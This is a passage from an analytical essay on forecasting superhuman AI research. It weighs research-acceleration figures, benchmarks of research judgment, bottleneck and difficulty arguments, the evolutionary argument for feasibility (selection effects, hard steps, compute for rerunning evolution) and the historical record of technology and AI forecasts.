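A tenfold speed-up would mean that researchers did ten days' work every day, which no amount of hiring could achieve. Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. She stresses that the calculation is very uncertain, and the match could be a coincidence. Anyone who doubts that Anthropic's researchers work ten times as fast as they used to has a reason to think that the acceleration is smaller than METR estimated, or that less of it comes from AI.

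### What AI researchers can and cannot yet do

Figures from a second company suggest a less dramatic speed-up. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. Performance varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI concluded that "humans are still central to AI development".

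These numbers are well below what benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that METR's benchmark implies for equally capable models. The benchmark length was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The length in the original *AI 2027* scenario was 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's.

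A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or somewhat under two years at METR's rate, so if ability in real work grew as fast as benchmark scores, it would trail them by that long. But Naam, a technologist and novelist, also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark between June and October. Four months is a short period, and researchers may give their agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide part of the gain. Still, a seed AI has to succeed in real laboratories, where instructions are vague and nobody has prepared a test. Naam's evidence is a strong reason not to read dates directly off METR's graph. It weakens the November forecast less, because that forecast relied mainly on a measured change in the pace of progress, although that measurement also came largely from benchmarks.

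A plausible cause of the difference between the two kinds of work is that reinforcement learning needs a grade for each attempt. A computer can grade a program or a calculation at once, but whether a research direction was worth taking may not be clear for a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reports that when METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests in November, models were weaker at those that needed judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

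Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested one part of research judgment more directly. They wrote eight open-ended problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as selecting training data, and gave each researcher, human or AI, 40 hours on one specialised chip. The researcher only chose experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate AI wrote and ran the code for everyone, so programming skill could not decide the outcome. At least two of 24 recruited experts tried each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard.

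The score is a ratio of computing time. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The scores of leading models have doubled every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn put this rate into the pre-November version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation.

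When performance is measured by the quality of the final result, regardless of how quickly the model reached it, it has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of a change of pace. Models have become much quicker at roughly matching a good expert's final result, but the margin by which they eventually beat it has grown slowly. The gain in speed is valuable to a laboratory short of computing time, but a problem that needs results beyond what experts now achieve depends more on improving the final result.

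Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI sort 540 of the models' final submissions by how new the method was, and none contained a component absent from the published literature. The human experts did no better on this test of originality, which seems to be the ability sceptics think models lack. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% altered a part. People have little chance to invent anything in a 40-hour exercise, so it cannot show whether models would fall behind in work where people do invent things.

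The best experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas one of the strongest models rarely repeated an experiment. In real research the scoring method is usually hidden, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems the drop might be due to chance, and the experts were never tested with the scoring method hidden. The test also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on.

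*TASTE* (2026), a benchmark by Baig and colleagues, also tests research judgment separately from programming. Jaffe and Sherburn note that it compares a model's choices with experts' preferences, whereas TasteVal compares them with the experiments' results. Experts can be wrong, so a model could lose marks on TASTE for a choice that would have turned out well.

Before handing its research agenda to an AI, a company would need some reason to trust the AI's choices over its own researchers'. The evaluations that models designed for METR do not provide one, because METR's staff found none of them useful. On present evidence, AI is good at pursuing a goal that somebody has defined, but it has not yet shown that it can decide which goals are worth pursuing. The forecasts depend heavily on how long people will have to supply that judgment, because the superhuman AI researcher must work without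 them.

### Slow steps and harder problems

Even if AI masters most research tasks, the remaining ones may hold everything back. Let p be the share of researchers' time that goes on work AI can take over, and let AI do that work s times as fast. The overall speed-up is then

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI takes over tasks that fill a fraction p of researchers' time, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however fast AI does those tasks. If AI instantly did the work that takes up 46% of researchers' time, research would be only about 1.9 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up, as in Cotra's calculation, requires AI to eliminate at least 90% of the time that research used to take.

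OpenAI's 46% and Cotra's factor of ten are therefore hard but not impossible to reconcile. The two figures come from different companies. OpenAI's also counts only tasks that agents finished without help, and an agent that does nine tenths of a job before a person corrects it saves nearly as much time as one that finishes. The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they can drop the slow steps or replace them with something AI does well, such as running many cheap experiments where they once spent a week choosing a good one.

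METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of particular bottlenecks from the public version. Limits on chips, power and money could still matter, as Cotra's second step implies, because extra labour adds less and less progress when the computation available for experiments stays fixed. A skill like the one TasteVal measures would ease the shortage of computation, since halving the hours a researcher needs on a chip helps as much as doubling the chip's speed.

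A more general argument of Naam's, which predates the latest figures, is that designing minds gets harder faster than minds improve. Suppose that a mind of ability N works at a rate of N, and that designing a mind of ability M takes Mᵏ units of work. A mind of ability N then needs

(2N)ᵏ / N = 2ᵏ × Nᵏ⁻¹

units of time to design one twice as able. If k is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If k is 2, each takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows down although the designers keep getting smarter. Progress speeds up only if k is less than 1.

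Nobody knows the value of k, or whether one number can describe ability at all. Naam's reasoning does show that the simplest argument for an explosion infers faster progress from better designers without accounting for how quickly the work gets harder. Cotra's third step also allows for the work getting harder. But besides improving its AI's ability, a company can run more copies of it and give them more computation, which may keep progress going even when k is above 1.

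If the growing difficulty of the work already outweighed the help from AI, progress should be slowing, but at Anthropic it has at least not slowed. Progress could still slow later, once the easier improvements run out. Naam's argument applies most directly to that later period, after a seed AI exists. To apply it earlier, one would have to show that difficulty rises steeply enough to stop people and AI before they finish the remaining work, and nobody has measured how much remains.

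## Whether the evolution of the brain shows the problem can be solved

Nobody has measured how much work human-level AI still needs, but evolution has already produced human-level intelligence once. Mutation and natural selection, with no designer, turned brainless creatures into people over hundreds of millions of years. Hans Moravec argued from the 1970s onwards that engineers should expect to match this in far less time. He compared them to inventors before the aeroplane, who knew from birds, bats and insects that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

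Chalmers gave the argument a simple form:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, without a miracle.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. People can therefore probably produce human-level AI before long.

Few people in this debate dispute the first premise. The researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the second in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) and found that either of two arguments could support it.

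### Two versions of the argument

The argument from problem difficulty uses evolution only as evidence that the problem is manageable:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

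Here "not hard" means that evolution would usually succeed on a planet with life, without extraordinary luck.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises but proposes a particular method, a program that generates many variants of a design, tests them, and makes altered copies of the best. It adds the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the selection that produced the human brain. Engineers could then get human-level AI by running such a program, even if they never understood the result. Neither version requires anyone to model an actual human brain, which Landgrebe and Smith say is impossible.

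The third premise of the argument from difficulty assumes that engineers search better than evolution does. Shulman's talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as fairly hard for evolution but fairly easy for modern societies. People can use theories and plan ahead, whereas evolution explores small changes to what already exists, though it has the advantage in time and numbers. Shulman treats evolution's success at solving a problem as an upper bound on the problem's difficulty, and expects the difficulty for people to be well below that bound if intelligent search is much faster.

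Engineers do not always outdo natural processes, though. Life began within about 700 million years of the first oceans, according to *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), while chemists have been trying to make it from simple chemicals since the 1950s and have not yet succeeded. The third premise therefore needs separate evidence about what engineers can do. Shulman and Bostrom add that anyone with enough of that evidence would not need the evolutionary argument.

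### The observation selection effect

Both versions also depend on the premise that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. The obvious evidence for this, that human intelligence did evolve, is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

Every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence or only one in 10^1000 does, because the planets where it never evolves have nobody to notice the failure. In the same way, someone who interviews only lottery winners will hear that everybody won, whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million.

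Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably have found no animals that use it, so its existence in bats and dolphins is good evidence that it is not that hard. But people could not have found human intelligence missing, however hard it was to evolve, because they would not exist without it.

### Two rules that give different answers

Philosophers disagree about how to allow for this effect. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should treat yourself as a random draw from everyone in your reference class, such as all intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also a reason to favour theories on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

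Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of the people created, and you then learn that your room number is between 1 and 10.

| Rule | Probability of heads before you learn your room | Probability of heads afterwards |
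|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SIA | 1% | 50% |

With SSA, you start at 50% because everybody in the reference class is in your position either way. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads, because all ten people would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% of the thousand would be after tails. With SIA, you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people, and learning your room number exactly cancels this.

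The same reasoning applies to planets. Imagine 1,000 planets with life and two theories that seem equally likely beforehand. One says intelligence evolves easily and 500 of the planets produce a civilisation, and the other says it is hard and only one does. If the reference class is members of civilisations, SSA leaves the odds at 50:50, because everybody in that class lives on a planet that produced one under either theory. SIA makes the easy theory 500 times as likely as the hard one, which gives it a probability of 99.8%.

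If hard evolution means that intelligence arises on only one planet in 10^1000, almost no evidence could overturn the conclusion that SIA supports. Even if biologists found evidence that made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as likely as easy evolution, someone who accepted SIA would still be almost certain that evolution was easy.

Shulman gives an example that makes SIA look reasonable. A radio station flips a coin and calls one number from the directory if it lands heads, or 100 numbers if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely. But people who aren't called still exist and can notice that their phones didn't ring, whereas nobody experiences not having evolved. Much of the dispute is about whether this difference matters.

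SIA also has consequences that few people accept. If you give any probability to an infinite universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain of it. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) object in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* that, under SIA, a theory would also be hard to refute if it gave every planet a vast number of copies on "other planes". SSA has its own problem, because its answers can change with the reference class and there is no agreed way to choose one.

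The selection effect therefore does not undermine the evolutionary argument's second premise for anyone who accepts SIA, but those who prefer SSA need evidence that is not undermined by this effect.

### Abilities that evolved more than once

Because humans exist, every ability they needed must have evolved at least once, but it need not have evolved twice. If an ability also evolved in animals outside the human line, that is evidence that it is not extremely hard for evolution to produce.

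The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses then evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use separately from people. The ancestors of crows and people diverged about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

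Later research adds to the list. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a review, reports that crows and parrots perform about as well as chimpanzees, although their brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400. *Time in mind*, another review, describes cuttlefish that can remember where and under what conditions they learned something, even though they have no hippocampus, the part of the brain that mammals use for such memories.

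Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from the earliest nervous systems to the brains of crows and elephants was probably not extremely hard. This matters for AI because engineers have to reproduce what brains do, not what came before them. They do have several reservations:

- An octopus's abilities might come from a design that cannot develop much further, just as a chess program's methods do not lead to general intelligence.
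- All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor. If nervous systems that could grow into intelligent brains were a one-in-a-trillion accident, all its descendants would have benefited. Eyes evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.
- The animals also shared one planet. If the asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs gave intelligence its chance, for example, then ravens, elephants and people all owe something to the same accident. Luck of this kind is less worrying for AI, since an engineer does not need an asteroid.

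*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises the idea that intelligent animals have separately evolved a kind of onboard computer, detachable from the senses and the body, that differs between species mainly in capacity. If that idea is wrong, a crow and an ape could pass the same test without having evolved the same general ability.

No other living species has human-level intelligence, but this may not show that the last step to it was hard. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that such intelligence may have evolved several times among early humans or other primates, and that our species then drove the others to extinction. If so, we would be the only living species with human-level intelligence even if it evolves easily.

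### Hard steps

The timing of events in Earth's history also provides evidence. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took roughly as long to evolve on Earth as the planet's total habitable period. The pace of evolution has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so he expected the average time intelligence needs to evolve to be either much shorter or much longer than the habitable period. If it were much shorter, people should have appeared earlier in Earth's history. Carter concluded that it is much longer, and that most planets like Earth never produce a civilisation.

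He suggested that a few "hard steps" cause the delay. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is unlikely to happen in the time available. The steps must happen in order, and each has a small chance of happening that stays the same from year to year.

Robin Hanson illustrated the consequence with an example about locks. People try to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and you hear only about the people who open all five within an hour. One of them might take 0.005 and 0.09 hours on the two easy locks and 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours on the other three. You can't tell from these times that one of those three locks is a hundred times as hard as another, and even a lock that took a million years on average would show a similar time.

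The times do, however, limit how many hard locks there can be. Suppose that a planet stays habitable for a period T and that intelligence needs n hard steps. Among the planets that succeed, the fraction that have done so by time t is

(t/T)ⁿ

On planets that complete all n hard steps within the habitable period T, an average of T/(n + 1) remains after the last step. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left, which fits best with about four hard steps. Hanson calculated that with seven steps, only 21% of the planets that completed them would have finished as early as Earth did. With 20 steps, the figure is about 1%, and with 100 it is less than one in a billion. So even with the selection effect, the history of life cannot have included hundreds of hard steps.

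The estimate of four depends on how long the Earth will remain habitable. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) supports a recent upper estimate of 1.86 billion more years, which would lower the best fit to between two and three. A letter in the review *Inference* gives two to ten as the range that roughly fits Earth's history.

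Where the hard steps fall matters more for AI than how many there are. The five candidates that Mills and colleagues found most often in earlier work are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Engineers building AI don't have to repeat the first four. The fifth falls within the last 6 million years or so, since people and chimpanzees had a common ancestor. If there were five hard steps and the last was the arrival of people, the chance that another fell within those 6 million years is about 0.5%. Under the model, two hard steps since that ancestor are therefore very unlikely, but one is possible, and the model cannot show how hard it was.

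Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the same approach to estimate how hard the steps were. They started with a prior that gave equal probability to every tenfold range of average waiting times up to 10^19 years. With three steps (life, complex cells and intelligence), they ended with about a 94% probability that the chance of success on a planet like Earth was below one in a trillion. But that probability was already 49% under their prior, and the timing of the steps can't be used to distinguish a very long average wait from a far longer one. The result also covers all the steps together, so if the origin of life accounts for most of the rarity, we learn little from it about how hard it was for brains to evolve.

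Mills and colleagues question the hard-steps model. They propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that people arrived late because the Earth could not support them earlier. People need at least 53% of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere reached reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history so far. A step that seems to have happened once may have happened several times, with the other lines dying out without a trace. Or the first species to take it may have filled the available niche. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

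Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the planet caused long delays but still argues that some evolutionary steps were hard. If changes such as the build-up of oxygen took 1.5 billion years in total, the best-fitting number of hard steps falls from four to between two and three. Watson still counts the combination of traits that separates people from other animals as an unlikely step, because a technological species could apparently have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years and only one did. A hard step at this point is the most worrying possibility for the evolutionary argument, because it would be close to what engineers want to build.

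If language was the hard part, however, engineers may already have got past it. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats symbolic language as one of two great bottlenecks, along with the genetic code. AI developers did not need machines to invent language, because they could train them on human writing.

Shulman and Bostrom find that SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve, while the support from SSA is mixed and perhaps moderate. They think the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not severely damage it. The evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways in which intelligence could have been extremely hard to evolve.

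### The cost of repeating evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also needs enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much by counting the neurons that a simulation would have to run:

1. There are about 10^19 insects. If each has 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10^24 neurons.
2. Other animals might raise the total tenfold, to 10^25.
3. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second, so running all of them at natural speed takes 10^28 FLOPS.
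4. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year multiplies this by 10^9, which gives 10^37 FLOPS.

The full range of the paper's estimates runs from 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS, because some models of a neuron are far more detailed than others. The crudest models in the paper need 1 to 10 FLOPS per neuron, which gives a total of at least 10^34 FLOPS, so the bottom of the range looks about a thousand times too low.

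Cotra later made a similar estimate in a report on AI forecasting. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) gives its main inputs as about 10^21 tiny worms alive at any time, 10,000 operations per second for each worm, and 10^16 seconds of evolution. Multiplying them gives 10^41 operations.

Companies rarely publish the size of their largest training runs, but we can estimate a generous upper limit. A million chips each doing 10^15 useful operations a second for a year would do about 3 × 10^28 operations, probably more than any training run up to late 2026. Grok 4 was trained on a fifth as many chips.

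| Computation | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Evolution, with 10^37 FLOPS for a year | 3 × 10^44 |
| Evolution, with Cotra's inputs | 10^41 |
| A million chips for a year | 3 × 10^28 |
| One human brain for 30 years, at 10^15 FLOPS | 10^24 |
| GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | About 10^23 |

Even Cotra's figure is about three trillion times the upper limit for a training run today, so nobody will repeat evolution neuron by neuron in the near future.

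An engineer would not have to copy evolution's waste. Natural selection rewards intelligence only when it helps an animal reproduce, and much selection is driven by other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might save a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or even 10^25, and that they have no good way to choose between these figures.

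The simulated animals also need an environment, which adds to the computation required. A commenter on *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* calculates that a realistic environment for every worm would multiply the total by about 10^7, but doubts that the worms need one.

Evolution may also have been lucky, in which case a single rerun would probably fail. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a forum discussion, uses the hard-steps model to estimate how much more time a rerun would need. The chance of completing n hard steps grows with the nth power of the time available, so if evolution had a chance p of succeeding, a rerun needs roughly (1/p)^(1/n) times as long to have a good chance. If p is 10^-20, the rerun needs 100 times as long with ten hard steps, but 10^20 times as long with one. A single very hard step in the evolution of the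 brain would therefore make the computing estimate useless as an upper bound.

### What present AI adds

AI developers use a training procedure that calculates which way to shift each weight, whereas evolution relies on random changes. This procedure has produced systems that write software and prove famous conjectures, using at least a trillion times less computation than either estimate for evolution. Both estimates were therefore far higher than what engineers needed for those abilities.

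One participant in the *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* discussion went further and dismissed the evolutionary figure altogether, because a forecast based on it would not have predicted the success of deep learning. Another replied that the figure was only an upper bound, and that a decade of progress did not rule out AGI needing around 10^40 operations. The reply is correct on this limited point, because present systems are not yet human-level and the computation they required cannot show how much the remaining abilities will require.

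Developers have also borrowed from evolution. Models learn from text written by people with evolved brains, and that text contains the results of thousands of years of human thought. A model trained on it did not have to discover counting or grammar from scratch. The low cost of training it therefore shows that these abilities are cheap to acquire from people, which is what matters to an engineer, but not that they were easy to evolve.

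Training an AI may have more in common with a person's education than with the evolution of a species. A commenter on *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines* argues that current AI works more like a brain than like evolution, and cites studies that found a simple mathematical mapping between brain scans and the inner layers of language models. If a brain does about 10^15 operations a second, as Cotra assumed, then 30 years of human life take about 10^24 operations. Training runs have passed that figure, so by this comparison computing power is no longer the obstacle. But a baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped for learning, and nobody knows how much of evolution's work a designer has to replace to give an AI the same head start.

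### Possibility and date

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. Its existence proves that a physical system of that size can learn to do everything human-level AI has to do from a few decades of experience. The selection effect does not weaken this proof, because one brain is enough to show that brains are possible, however rare they are in the universe.

The evolution of the brain doesn't show how soon people can build human-level AI. People in 1600 could also have pointed to the brain as proof that human-level intelligence is possible, yet human-level AI was at least four centuries away. Similarly, people saw birds fly for all of human history before anyone built an aeroplane. People's knowledge and tools have changed since 1600, but these are not part of the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence is easy to evolve, it took more than 500 million years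 to get from the first simple nervous systems to people, and nobody knows how to convert that into years of engineering.

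## What past forecasts about hard technologies show

The evolution of the brain gives no date for human-level AI, so people on both sides also cite past forecasts. Most of the stories they tell are true. Some argue that human-level AI could come soon, because scientists have called inventions impossible or remote shortly before somebody made them. Others think it is far off, and point to the AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s, who expected thinking machines within a generation and did not get them.

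### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

In August 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright left their camp in North Carolina after a bad season. Their new glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and it sometimes turned the opposite way from what the pilot intended. In a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, quoted in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, Wilbur said he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and that two years later they were flying. He said the mistake had shocked him so much that he had refrained from all predictions since.

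Wilbur did not know in August 1901 that some of the published figures for air pressure on wings were wrong. Orville found errors in them that autumn with a small wind tunnel he had made from a starch box.

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". He was right about the method he knew, firing particles at atoms one by one, which took far more energy than it released. But the physicist Leo Szilard is supposed to have thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. In a chain reaction, each nucleus that reacts releases neutrons that make further nuclei react, so the process keeps itself going.

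In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Leo Szilard that a nuclear chain reaction was only a "remote possibility". Fermi ran the first one in Chicago in December 1942.

Toby Ord uses all three cases in his book *The Precipice* to warn against trusting experts who say a technology is impossible or distant, and Yudkowsky's fire-alarm argument relies on the same cases. Michael Aird, in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), agreed with much of what Ord and Yudkowsky concluded but thought the cases were weaker evidence than the two implied.

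### Aird's criticism and the replies

Aird pointed out that the evidence that Wilbur made this forecast is his own recollection seven years later. Wilbur might have invented the remark to make the achievement sound greater, misremembered it, or said it in frustration without meaning it as a forecast. He also never published it, so it tells us little about forecasts that experts make in public.

Wilbur told the story more than once. *Not within a Thousand Years*, a web page about the 1901 glider, quotes another account in which he predicted that men would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. All the versions are recollections, and they give different numbers, but in all of them Wilbur was deeply discouraged. He was 34, so fifty years and "not within our lifetime" were much the same forecast.

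The criticism of the Fermi case comes from one of Ord's own footnotes. When somebody asked Fermi what he meant by "remote possibility", he said ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. If Fermi's estimates were sound, about one in ten of the events he rated at ten per cent should have happened, and this may have been one of them. We would need a fair sample of his other forecasts to judge how good he was at forecasting.

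According to another of Ord's footnotes, Rutherford's dismissal annoyed Szilard so much that he looked for a way to prove it wrong. The forecast therefore helped cause its own failure. Historians dispute exactly when Szilard had his idea and how much of the problem he had solved. Rutherford may also have foreseen a weapon and hidden what he really thought.

Aird's most general objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky probably chose the cases because they fitted the argument. Suppose experts have called 1,000 technologies remote. If they were wrong about 1% of them, there are ten mistakes, and if they were wrong about half, there are 500. An author could find three examples either way. Three cases drawn at random would be much better evidence, because the chance that all three were mistakes would be one in eight if experts were wrong half the time, but one in a million if they were wrong 1% of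 the time.

Several commenters on Aird's post defended the cases. One argued that Szilard's annoyance makes the Rutherford story stronger, because nobody could have guessed that a dismissal would prompt the discovery. And if dismissals regularly had this effect, experts' denials would be misleading. Aird accepted that his objection was weaker than he had thought.

Another commenter replied that a badly worded forecast misleads people as much as a bad one. If experts say "remote" when they mean ten per cent, the public can't tell from their statements whether a technology is close. Aird answered that people can ask for a number, as they did with Fermi. The commenter also pointed out that, even by his own number, Fermi thought a chain reaction was probably impossible less than four years before he ran one. Even the best-placed physicist didn't have the facts that would have settled the question.

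Daniel Kokotajlo, who later joined the AI Futures Project, answered the complaint about selection by arguing that hand-picked cases still count if they come from a small enough pool. If history contains 100 technologies as important as aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, and both of these took almost the whole world by surprise, then at least 2% of such technologies did. That is a sound lower limit, but it is compatible with experts being right nearly all the time.

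Hiroshima was a surprise partly because of wartime secrecy. Harry Truman did not learn of the bomb project while he was Vice President, and most people working on it did not know its purpose. Aird thought in 2020 that AI research was far more open. Kokotajlo answered that it might become secret before the decisive advances, and Anthropic's cuts to the public version of METR's 2026 assessment support his view.

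The cases show that a leading expert can be badly wrong about a technology a few years before it is invented, even when that expert goes on to invent it. They do not show how often this happens. The inventions also did not always follow quickly. Szilard had his idea in 1933, but nobody could have built a uranium reactor until chemists discovered at the end of 1938 that the uranium nucleus splits. The first chain reaction came nine years after Rutherford's remark.

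### The promises of early AI researchers

The record on AI itself begins with forecasts that were too optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to the original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research on AI risk. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be technically capable "of doing any work that a man can do".

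Muehlhauser thinks it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage expects people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. But people could keep a comparative advantage even if machines could do every job. If a machine is 100 times as productive as a person at accounts and twice as productive at repairs, it can still make economic sense to leave the repairs to people while machines are scarce. Simon's economic forecast is therefore weak evidence that he meant something less than human-level AI.

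Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 his date for an ultraintelligent machine was about 1994, sixteen years later than his earlier guess.

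The most extreme forecast of the period may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also credited a robot with abilities it didn't have and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that it would take between four and four hundred years, though the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found for this dates from 1981.

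Less famous researchers were more cautious. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when human-level computing systems would arrive, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected them within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* observed that time had not yet refuted almost three quarters of these forecasts. That was true until 2022, when the 20-to-50-year forecasts expired, so about 59% of the respondents have now proved too optimistic.

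### Lighthill's report and the Fifth Generation project

Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill, an outsider to the field, to assess AI. It published his survey, with replies from AI researchers and others, in a volume known as the Lighthill report (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). His part, *Artificial intelligence*, records that researchers who had entered the field with high hopes around 1950 or 1960 were disappointed, but that respected scientists were still writing to him in 1972 about an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000.

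Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its problem gets bigger. If each chess position allows about 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 810,000 sequences, and looking eight ahead means about 656 billion. A program that did well in a small world, such as a table with a few coloured blocks, could therefore fail in a larger one. He found that programs succeeded only when people had supplied them with detailed knowledge of the problem, and he judged a general-purpose program to be "as remote as ever".

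Lighthill was right that nobody would build one in the twentieth century. He was less reliable on particular abilities. He wrote that machine recognition of handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using a neural network designed by Yann LeCun and his colleagues to read millions of cheques a day. Like Rutherford, Lighthill had reasoned correctly from the methods of his time, but a method that learned from examples made the task possible.

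Because of the report, the academic establishment lost confidence in British AI for almost a decade. Interest revived in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists in a narrow field. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. The Japanese project produced specialised computers for logical reasoning, but not the machines its planners had hoped would converse and translate like people.

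Muehlhauser doubts that the enthusiasm of the 1980s was about human-level AI, though critics often count the project as another broken promise of it. He points out that most of the enthusiasm concerned useful products for narrow tasks. A literature search found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. In a 1984 panel discussion, senior researchers were already warning that inflated hopes could lead to an "AI winter". The popular idea that experts have promised human-level AI in every decade therefore fits the 1960s much better than the 1980s.

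### Armstrong and Sotala's study

Anecdotes from either side don't show how forecasts have done overall. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to find out using a database of 257 predictions, dating back to the 1950s, that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year by which the forecaster thought human-level AI was 50% likely if they gave one.

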